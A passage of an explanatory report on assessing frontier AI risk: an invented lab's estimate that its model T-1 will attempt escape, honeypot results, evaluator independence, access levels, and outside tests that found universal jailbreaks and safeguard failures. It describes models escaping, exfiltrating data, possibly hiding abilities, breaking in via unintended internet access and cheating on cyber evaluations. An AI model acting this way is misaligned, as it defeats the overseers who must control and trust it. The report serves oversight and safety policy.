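| What would change it | We will reassess the risk within 14 days if T-1 gets data out again, solves four-hour hacking tasks or gains permission to start training runs. |
| Approval | Chief risk officer, 26 April 2027 |

Tarn's estimate is the product of three probabilities: a 20% chance that T-1 makes a serious attempt to escape in the next three months, a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 2% chance that the escaped copy contributes to a catastrophe.

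0.20 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

With more pessimistic values of 50%, 20% and 10%, the result is 1 in 100. The estimate is therefore uncertain by a factor of 50, and Tarn is right to give both figures.

Tarn has measured only part of this. When 300 attempts all fail, the highest plausible success rate is 3/300, or 1% per attempt, by a standard rule of thumb. Tarn used 5% because a model escaping for its own reasons may behave differently from one following a tester's instructions. Even a 1% rate would be dangerous if T-1 kept trying. It would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.99^50), so the evidence on opportunity is reassuring only if T-1 rarely tries.

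That makes the honeypot results important, but they are less impressive than they look. Three violations in 400 tests is 0.75%. If all three came from the 276 tests in which T-1 didn't mention a test, the rate in those was 1.1%, and T-1 may have suspected a test in some of them without writing it down. The 20% chance of an attempt is also Tarn's own judgment, made seven weeks after it discovered a real escape. Because Tarn gave a number instead of writing only "low", an official who thinks 50% is more realistic can substitute that and get 1 in 2,000.

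The page should include the false alarm rate because a monitor that flagged every session would catch all 200 violations and be useless. At a 2% rate, staff would have to dismiss 800 false alarms for every 40,000 sessions. The full assessment should explain who dismisses them and how quickly.

### Three faults and how to spot them

A risk report's conclusion may rest on a single untested premise if the report describes a safeguard in the present tense, with no date or test result. In February, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers, programs that block dangerous answers, among its main protections against chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web later reported, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that these classifiers had not been running on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The February rating therefore relied on a protection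 that didn't cover everyone, and apparently nobody had checked. This doesn't show that any contractor misused a model.

A better sentence would be: "On 12 January we sent 500 prohibited requests through each of the six routes people can use to reach the model, and the classifiers blocked at least 490 on each route." To write that, someone has to list all the routes, and might then notice that contractors use a different one.

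Authors can also make a test sound broader than it was. Three days after publishing its analysis of Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected the text to make clear that its red team had attacked one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole system. The company dated and published the correction, which is good practice, but anyone who read only the first version would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

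Sometimes the company has tested the premise, but the test is reliable only if the premise is true. Much of Anthropic's August argument depends on the claim that its models are bad at acting covertly. The evidence is that they did poorly in tests of this ability, but a model that was good at acting covertly might hide that ability. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, and notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would fail without it. He is less convinced that the company would notice misbehavior. In one set of tests, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic discovered the resulting break-ins only when the events at OpenAI led it to review old records.

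**A threshold changed after the result.** When "updated", "clarified" or "refined" appears near a statement that the model is below the threshold, readers should look for the old version. Suppose Tarn has promised to reassess T-1 if it solves four-hour hacking tasks, and it then solves 4.5-hour tasks. If the next report says T-1 is "well below our updated threshold of six hours", that is true but hides the fact that T-1 crossed the original threshold.

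Anthropic has changed its rules in ways that raise this question. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late, then extended the testing interval from three months to six, saying this would prevent rushed work. Between the February and August reports, it revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. The weapons threshold now depends on whether a model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Mowshowitz accepts this as the main scenario but worries about models that could help in other ways.

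The reasons for changing a threshold may be good. Mowshowitz argues that a company that could never relax a rule would never adopt a strict one, but he wants a much higher bar for changing rules when a result is pending. Anthropic's log gives the dates and reasons for its changes, but not the results the company had already seen. A report could settle the matter in two sentences, one judging the model against both versions of the threshold and the other stating whether the people who approved the change knew the result.

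**Authors often give a plan instead of stating what would change their conclusion.** Anthropic's February summary on automated research ends with the hope of developing new assessment methods as the current ones stop being informative. This is a sensible plan, but readers can't use it to tell when "very low" is no longer true.

The sabotage chapter of the same report is better. Anthropic wrote that serious sabotage would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight, depending also on the models' goals and on the monitoring. Readers can compare that condition with what the company later discloses about its use of AI. Tarn's summary also attaches a deadline to each condition. If a report has neither conditions nor deadlines, its rating can stay the same whatever happens.

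### What confidentiality protects and what it costs

Some secrecy is justified because details of a company's defenses would help a thief. Delaney and colleagues compare their confidential annex on insiders to security testers' reports, which companies rarely publish. They add that a misbehaving AI model might learn from a published report how to avoid detection. Companies also want to protect their training methods from competitors, but that is a weaker reason to hide something that affects the public.

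Redactions make the argument harder for readers to check. If Tarn published its summary but removed its 5% estimate of the chance that an escape succeeds, readers would know only that the figure is between 0 and 100%. At 100%, the risk would be 0.20 × 1 × 0.02, or 1 in 250, which is 20 times Tarn's estimate. Readers would have to take Tarn's word for the difference. In Anthropic's February report, one entry in the table of contents reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't tell from the table what subject is missing.

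Companies can often publish a result without the method. Tarn could tell the public that its monitor caught 94% of planted violations and keep secret which kinds it missed. The figure would let readers compare Tarn with other companies and notice if the monitor got worse, but it would not help an attacker much.

People who have seen the full text can also check the public version. Anthropic promises to share its unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom could object if the public version were misleading. These employees know the company well, but they also work for it. Outside reviewers are more independent, but the company may still control what they publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, and that it made no redactions.

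## Choosing an external evaluator and agreeing on access

A developer's power to veto an outside review, which Anthropic had over METR's, depends on the terms the two sides agree beforehand. They usually negotiate these terms case by case in confidential contracts, which limit what the evaluator can find out and what it can tell the public.

### The question and the kind of evaluator

Before looking for an evaluator, a developer should write down the question it wants answered. Tarn AI, the invented company from the previous sections, might ask whether its model T-1 can break into a well-defended network, whether the argument in its risk report is sound, or whether staff actually need a second person's approval to copy the model's weights. Tarn would learn almost nothing about one of these questions by answering another.

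Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an evaluator can answer a narrow question correctly and still leave readers with a false impression of the company:

- The company submits its best-behaved model while a riskier version is in use elsewhere.
- It changes a filter or adds a tool after the test.
- Its components are safe separately but unsafe in combination.
- It protects its public product well but leaves its training servers exposed.

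Tarn can reduce this danger by giving the evaluator a list of every model version in use and having the evaluator identify in its report the versions that nobody tested.

| Kind of evaluator | Examples | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government body | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI | Weapons and hacking tests that draw on classified information | Needs the company's consent to test an unreleased model |
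| Non-profit | METR, Apollo Research | Tests of autonomy and deception; reviews of risk reports | Small staff; relies on companies for access |
| Specialist | SecureBio (biology), Gray Swan (attacks on safeguards) | One kind of risk or safeguard | Covers only its own field |
| Audit firm | Schellman | Whether controls exist and staff follow them | Usually knows less about how models behave |

Few organisations can answer all of Tarn's questions, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole result. Anthropic uses several evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

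Qualified evaluators are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. An evaluator of METR's size could not do this at a company with thousands of employees.

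### Who selects and pays

Developers usually select their own evaluators, who are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from the companies. Paying the same fee whatever the result doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because an evaluator may still worry about getting the next contract.

Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain industrial plants there have had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. The rules for auditors looked strict. The state recertified auditors every two years, limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could strike off any auditor who filed a false report.

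Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
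2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

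Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants assigned to them under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from a different set of auditors. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

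Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts together, so the experiment can't show what a common pool would achieve alone. They think the parts depend on one another. For example, plants could undermine higher fees with side payments if nobody checked the readings. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

The most useful lesson for AI is that certification and rotation did not keep auditors honest while the plants hired and paid them. Illinois sets qualifications for auditors but leaves developers to hire them, so it could have the same problem.

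Parts of the new system would be easy to copy. For example, a second evaluator could repeat a random 20% of T-1's hacking tests on the same version of the model. But two experts may honestly disagree about whether the risk of misalignment is "low", whereas two laboratories can agree on how much of a pollutant is in a water sample. Paying for accuracy would therefore work better for capability tests than for reviews of an argument.

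Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas few organisations can test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and the developer has to trust them with its secrets. But random assignment would prevent a developer from punishing an evaluator such as METR by giving the next model to someone else. A common pool wouldn't prevent this, and it would change little for METR, which doesn't take payment for its evaluations.

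The plants' response depended on a regulator that acted on bad readings. The US state laws mostly require disclosure, so a bad test result may damage only a developer's reputation, unless the developer also breaks its own framework.

Brundage and colleagues suggest other sources of money, such as an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, or insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. They don't recommend any one of these because there is little evidence on how well they work. Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Those limits would be difficult to meet here because a firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord, for equal fees, would get 17% of its revenue from each.

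### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. Black-box access lets evaluators send the model requests and read its outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings or train it further, and white-box access gives them full access to those workings. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

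| | AL1: black-box | AL2: grey-box | AL3: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Use before release, including versions without refusal training; the model's written reasoning; the option to turn off safety filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; the probability of each word the model produces; safety filters' responses | All internal activity; custom methods of fine-tuning; direct tests of the safety filters |
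| Information | System prompt; outline of the training data; company's statements about its own tests; how its safeguards perform | How the company ran its tests; tool settings | Full test reports and transcripts; breakdown of the training data; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or cases where the release decision depends on the result |

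With AL1, Tarn's evaluator could conclude that ordinary prompting and tools did not get T-1 to break into a test network. Testing at this level would catch obvious dangers. With AL2, the evaluator could add that T-1 still failed after further training on hacking examples, which is much better evidence that it lacks the ability. With AL3, the evaluator could also look for internal signs that T-1 was deliberately underperforming, and check Tarn's own results against the transcripts.

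The probabilities in AL2 help evaluators measure rare behavior. Suppose T-1 gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 300 times has a 26% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999^300). With the probabilities, an evaluator who knows which answer to look for can calculate how likely it is without waiting for it to appear.

Deeper access creates security risks. Evaluators can use these probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and a malicious one could use a version without refusals to help carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts, logging what they do and showing the most sensitive documents only on site. They consider AL2 clearly within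 reach of frontier companies. As of January, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so AL3 was still experimental.

Charnock and colleagues also match the levels to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU Code, with AL1 as the minimum. This is their interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may read the Code differently.

An evaluator needs to talk to staff, even with documents and access to the model. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none, and that auditors need "access to people, primarily". Tarn's contract should therefore name the engineers the evaluator may interview and allow interviews without a manager present.

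### Time and working conditions

The EU Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is too little time to qualify even as AL1 access. An evaluator with so little time has to rely on existing tests, and usually can't design new ones or rerun those that failed.

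Tarn plans to release T-1 on 15 April 2027. If it allows 20 business days to find an evaluator, 20 for the tests and 10 to write and correct the report, it has to start on 4 February, ten weeks before the release. That is 70 of the roughly 110 days that Gomez and colleagues estimate between major model releases. Tarn would also have to hand over the model by 4 March, when the model may still be in training. The contract should therefore require Tarn to report later changes to the model and let the evaluator repeat the most important tests on the final version.

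Technical problems can use up much of this time. Brundage and colleagues list low request limits, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and developers that switch to a weaker version of the model without notice when their servers are busy. The contract should fix the model version and the request limit, and name an engineer to deal with faults. It should also prohibit the developer from training on the evaluator's questions. Companies often decline to promise this, but a model trained on the questions may score well or badly for reasons unrelated to its ability.

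### What an assurance level means

Charnock and colleagues classify what the evaluator receives, while Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to classify how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion about the company. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, since an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Evidence | Can detect | Can't rule out | Estimated cost |
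|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of testing one system; some internal documents; the company's word | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work; grey-box access; decision records; interviews across the company | Careless safety work; cherry-picked results; staff not following policy in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
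| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring; white-box access to all models; the right to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

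The two scales don't match exactly. An AAL-1 audit can include the scores the model gives to possible next words, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box access. White-box access to one model wouldn't be enough for AAL-3, because the auditor might still know nothing about the company's other models or how it decides to release them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced systems. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year and AAL-3 possibly in early 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily.

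The cost estimates are very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for large developers. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost Tarn 0.05% of its $2 billion annual revenue. Finding enough auditors for months of work will be harder than paying for them.

### Who may publish, and what happens after a bad finding

In October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

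METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, so readers know that something important is missing. METR also published a table of the main evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the conclusions, which is a serious limitation because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company may redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from embedded evaluators' reports, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The word "proprietary" could cover nearly everything a developer does. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recommends filing an unredacted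 version with a regulator and having someone adjudicate disputed redactions. That would protect trade secrets without leaving the final decision on redactions to the developer.

The contract should also state what happens after a bad finding, because by then the two sides may disagree about almost everything. Suppose the evaluator finds on 25 March that T-1 solves half of the hacking tasks that take an expert five hours. Tarn's own tests put the figure at 3.2 hours, and its trigger for a reassessment is four. Tarn's contract might provide that:

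- the evaluator informs the chief risk officer and the board's risk committee within 24 hours;
- Tarn has five business days to point out factual errors or repeat the test;
- the report includes Tarn's objections and the evaluator's replies;
- Tarn does not release T-1 until the chief risk officer has answered the finding in writing;
- the evaluator may publish the result on the day of the release, or give it to a regulator at once if lives are in danger.

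Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies have a fair chance to correct mistakes, with arbitration if the company and the auditor can't agree. They also want the auditor to choose the methods and criteria, ideally writing them down before seeing any results. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company could avoid a bad finding by withholding the evidence for it.

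### Evaluators hired by the developer

A developer that hires its own evaluator can start immediately, choose the best experts for the question and share its secrets only with people it trusts. This requires no new law or agency. The White House accord takes this approach.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord does not define who counts as independent, what qualifications evaluators need or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An evaluator might even review controls it had helped design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services, and proposes minimum qualifications, independent quality checks and, where appropriate, accreditation. These proposals would help firms like Schellman, but the gap in the accord is real. The experience in Gujarat suggests, however,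 that accreditation matters less than who selects and pays the auditor.

### Licensed verification bodies

Under the pending FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license and oversee independent verification bodies. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office describes two groups of companies that would need outside scrutiny, based on revenue and AI development spending over three years. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would need a yearly compliance audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed body for ongoing assessment.

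This body could see unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional suspension order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

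Under this bill, a bad finding could have serious consequences, which neither the state laws nor the accord provides for. But weighing a model's benefits against its risks is a political judgment as well as a technical one, and two competent bodies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The developer would also hire the body, and the summary mentions no other source of payment. Gujarat also certified its auditors, but they still filed false reports for the plants that hired them. The bill would require an annual report to Congress on the bodies' independence, which might reveal such a problem after it had developed. If the department assigned the bodies and paid them from a levy, the arrangement would be closer to the one that worked in Gujarat.

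The bill would also stop states from imposing new auditing, transparency and incident reporting obligations for frontier AI. If the federal licensing system took longer than planned, developers could face weaker outside checks in the meantime. Khan raises this concern about OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, which also relies on qualified private auditors who mostly don't exist yet.

### Government testing

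Khan argues that the government could test the models itself. Governments usually turn to private assessors when there is too much work for officials, but the United States has only about five frontier developers. Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees and can use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. Creating a profession of private assessors might take longer than expanding CAISI.

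But CAISI has to compete with AI companies for staff. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year. Khan expects a shortage of experts to be a bigger constraint than computing power. Many of those experts would come from the companies they tested and might hope to return, so the government would need rules on recusal and waiting periods. Companies could also gain influence by helping to design the tests.

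The government's power to act on the results matters as much as who runs the tests. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed mandatory CAISI evaluations before release, but under its proposal CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan objects that this would make the requirement weakest when CAISI was busiest. Anthropic's proposal that month would have let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed. This would provide more protection, but a mistaken or politically motivated official could keep a safe and useful model from the public.

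### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, alongside testing and auditing.

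Anthropic committed to external evaluation without waiting for a law to require it. By October it had given six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The best argument for embedding evaluators in a company is that dangerous events can happen long before a model is ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators can also examine whether the company's monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo Research stands to benefit from embedding, since it has taken steps toward becoming an embedded evaluator, but the incident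 supports its argument.

Critics worry that the evaluators will become too close to the developer's staff. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo expects evaluators to find it hard to criticise people they drink with on Fridays. METR already had some of these ties. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would probably have to withdraw. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but they could still influence its evaluators. Rotating the evaluators might help, although METR may struggle to replace them because so few people are qualified.

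Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The comparison with bank supervisors fails on this point, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks more generally whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei made the proposal.

A law could address much of this objection by giving evaluators a right to stay, to see what they ask for and to report to a regulator without the company's permission. If the regulator also chose the evaluators, Anthropic could not replace METR with a friendlier team. Without such a law, embedded evaluators may learn more than any outside tester, but only as long as the company lets them.

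## What outside tests of models have found

The main argument for giving outsiders early access to models is that they will find problems the developer misses. Checking this means looking at whether outsiders have found dangerous capabilities, or failures of the safeguards against misuse, that the developer had missed or underrated, and whether those findings changed anyone's decisions.

In the cases published in 2025 and 2026, outsiders repeatedly got past safeguards, and developers then worked to fix them. The results of outside tests for dangerous capabilities mostly matched those of the developers' own tests. None of these cases shows a developer canceling a release, or moving a model to a higher risk category, because of an outside test.

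### What a fair comparison would need

In a fair comparison, the developer and the outside evaluator would test the same version of the model. Each would record its results before seeing the other's, because an evaluator who knows how the developer rated the model may look harder for evidence of that rating, or stop after finding some. Readers would also need to know what access each had, because they can learn little about the model or the evaluator if the evaluator finds nothing while the safety filters are on.

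None of the cases below clearly meets all these conditions. Developers usually publish outside results next to their own without saying which team finished first. The version tested also often differs from the one released. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that they differed slightly from the released model. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests, and that the model card did not mention them.

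The nearest thing to a like-for-like comparison concerns GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two scores for a SecureBio test about fixing problems in virology experiments. OpenAI measured 55.8%, or 63.1% after adjusting for refusals, and SecureBio measured 57.8%. OpenAI appears to count every refusal as a correct answer when it adjusts a score, while SecureBio leaves out the questions that the model refused. The gap between OpenAI's two figures implies that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. By SecureBio's method, OpenAI's result would therefore be:

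55.8 / (100 − 7.3) = 60.2%

That is 2.4 percentage points above SecureBio's figure, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a test of 322 questions. Both teams found that Astra scored far above the 22.1% average of the 36 virology experts who had taken the test. But both teams relied on questions from SecureBio, so they could have missed the same problems even where their results agree.

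### Failures of safeguards

The clearest findings from outside tests concern safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI, the US government's testing body, attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites.

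CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI's team included experts in both conventional security and AI agents, and a team with only one of these skills might have stopped at the first conclusion.

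This case answers only part of the question. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked it after the release, so it found the flaws too late to affect the decision to launch. The flaws also mainly endangered ChatGPT's own users and did not make the model more useful to someone planning a mass-casualty attack.

From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried to defeat the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with certain guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a safeguard, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI tried again.

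UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Some revealed configuration mistakes in OpenAI's products that let harmful content through without triggering any check. OpenAI changed the products, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers. By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Attacks that worked on every prohibited request now required sophisticated methods, and developing one triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished.

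OpenAI had switched off those bans for the testers, who also knew more about the safeguards than a criminal would, so some of the failures they found would have been much harder to reach from outside. That makes each failure less alarming, but it also shows why deep access is useful, since the testers could find weaknesses before anyone else did.

VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities. FAR.AI also criticised the design because its protections relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools. An attacker who got past that monitoring might face few other barriers.

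In April 2026, UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. After six hours of expert work, it had developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to ignore its restrictions across many different requests. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent.

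OpenAI made several changes in response, but it gave UK AISI a version with a configuration problem, so UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model without that confirmation. According to the system card, the final configuration blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks from OpenAI's other outside testing campaigns, which gives some reassurance about those attacks but not about the ones UK AISI found.

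UK AISI also published the finding in its own report, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's account alone. Of all the published cases, this one comes closest to a yes on both parts of the question, because an outsider found a serious failure shortly before release and the developer changed its safeguards. However, the release went ahead before anyone outside the company had confirmed the fix.

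Fixes for jailbreaks may not last. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers develop something similar, a developer that blocks one jailbreak may soon face another.

### Dangerous capabilities

The findings on capabilities are less dramatic. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cybersecurity but below "Critical". In OpenAI's own tests, the model completed 14 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 also found credible flaws in widely used software, but did not turn any into a complete, working attack without help.

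Three outsiders tested the same skills:

- Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of attempts at its long hacking scenarios, up from 9% for GPT-5.4. The cost of each success fell by a factor of 2.7.
- UK AISI had the model attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 had never succeeded.
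- CAISI measured better scores than for earlier GPT models on two kinds of test. But when its specialists probed the model by hand, they saw only a marginal increase over GPT-5.3-Codex.

These findings are all consistent with OpenAI's rating, so the outside testers confirmed it and it did not change. But they gave very different impressions of how much the model had improved. Irregular's result alone suggests that the model's hacking ability had roughly tripled, while the specialists' comments alone suggest that it had barely improved.

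The numbers are also less precise than they look. On UK AISI's hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 71.4% with five tries per task. The margins of error were 12.9 and 19.8 percentage points, so the ranges overlap. If GPT-5.5's true success rate on the corporate network was 10%, there was a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten attempts would fail, and UK AISI could then have reported that the model was unable to complete the attack.

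Such tests may also overstate the danger. The Decoder notes that the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, and UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. But UK AISI also found that performance was still rising when the model reached its computing limit, so an attacker who could afford more computing power might get more out of it.

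OpenAI again rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biology. SecureBio tested it over six weekdays, from 2 to 9 April, with the biological content filters off. The model beat every human expert score on tests of expert knowledge, but it did worse than the expert benchmark on some of OpenAI's own tests, including one on finding errors in published laboratory procedures. The tests measure different things, and both results fit a "High" rating. CAISI found no broad increase in the model's ability to help experts in ways that matter for national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 without refusals.

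SecureBio said it had not systematically tried to jailbreak the model, so it could not tell whether the safeguards would stop a determined user. It also found that a high refusal rate made one of its agent tests hard to interpret.

GPT-6 Astra offers the best candidate for a capability that an outsider detected but the developer's tests didn't show. OpenAI used four new or retained tests to decide whether the model had reached "Critical" for biology, and Astra fell short of the threshold on all four. On one of them, predicting whether modified viral shells will assemble properly, Astra scored almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (0.528 versus 0.529).

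SecureBio found more progress when it let the model work as an agent. In one test, models rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. A version of Astra without refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had seen complete its protein design task within the limits on time and computing. In another test, on evading biosecurity screening, Astra gave the first answer to earn full marks, although SecureBio's experts doubted it would work well in practice.

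OpenAI kept the rating at "High". That may well be right, because Astra's average score on the screening test was almost identical to Sol's (0.728 against 0.726), and Astra did worse than Sol on one of SecureBio's knowledge tests. The two sets of results still give different impressions of how fast the danger is growing, and a decision based only on OpenAI's viral shell test would have missed the gains in agent work.

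Outsiders can also underestimate a model. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release in April 2026 and found significant improvement in simulated attacks. It later received a newer version, which it describes as stronger and which became the first model to complete both of its simulated networks. Anyone who relied on the first report would have underestimated the newer version. UK AISI could test only the version it had, so it didn't necessarily make a mistake. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had meanwhile seen Mythos find thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and write working attacks for them without human guidance.

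### Misbehavior that came up during tests

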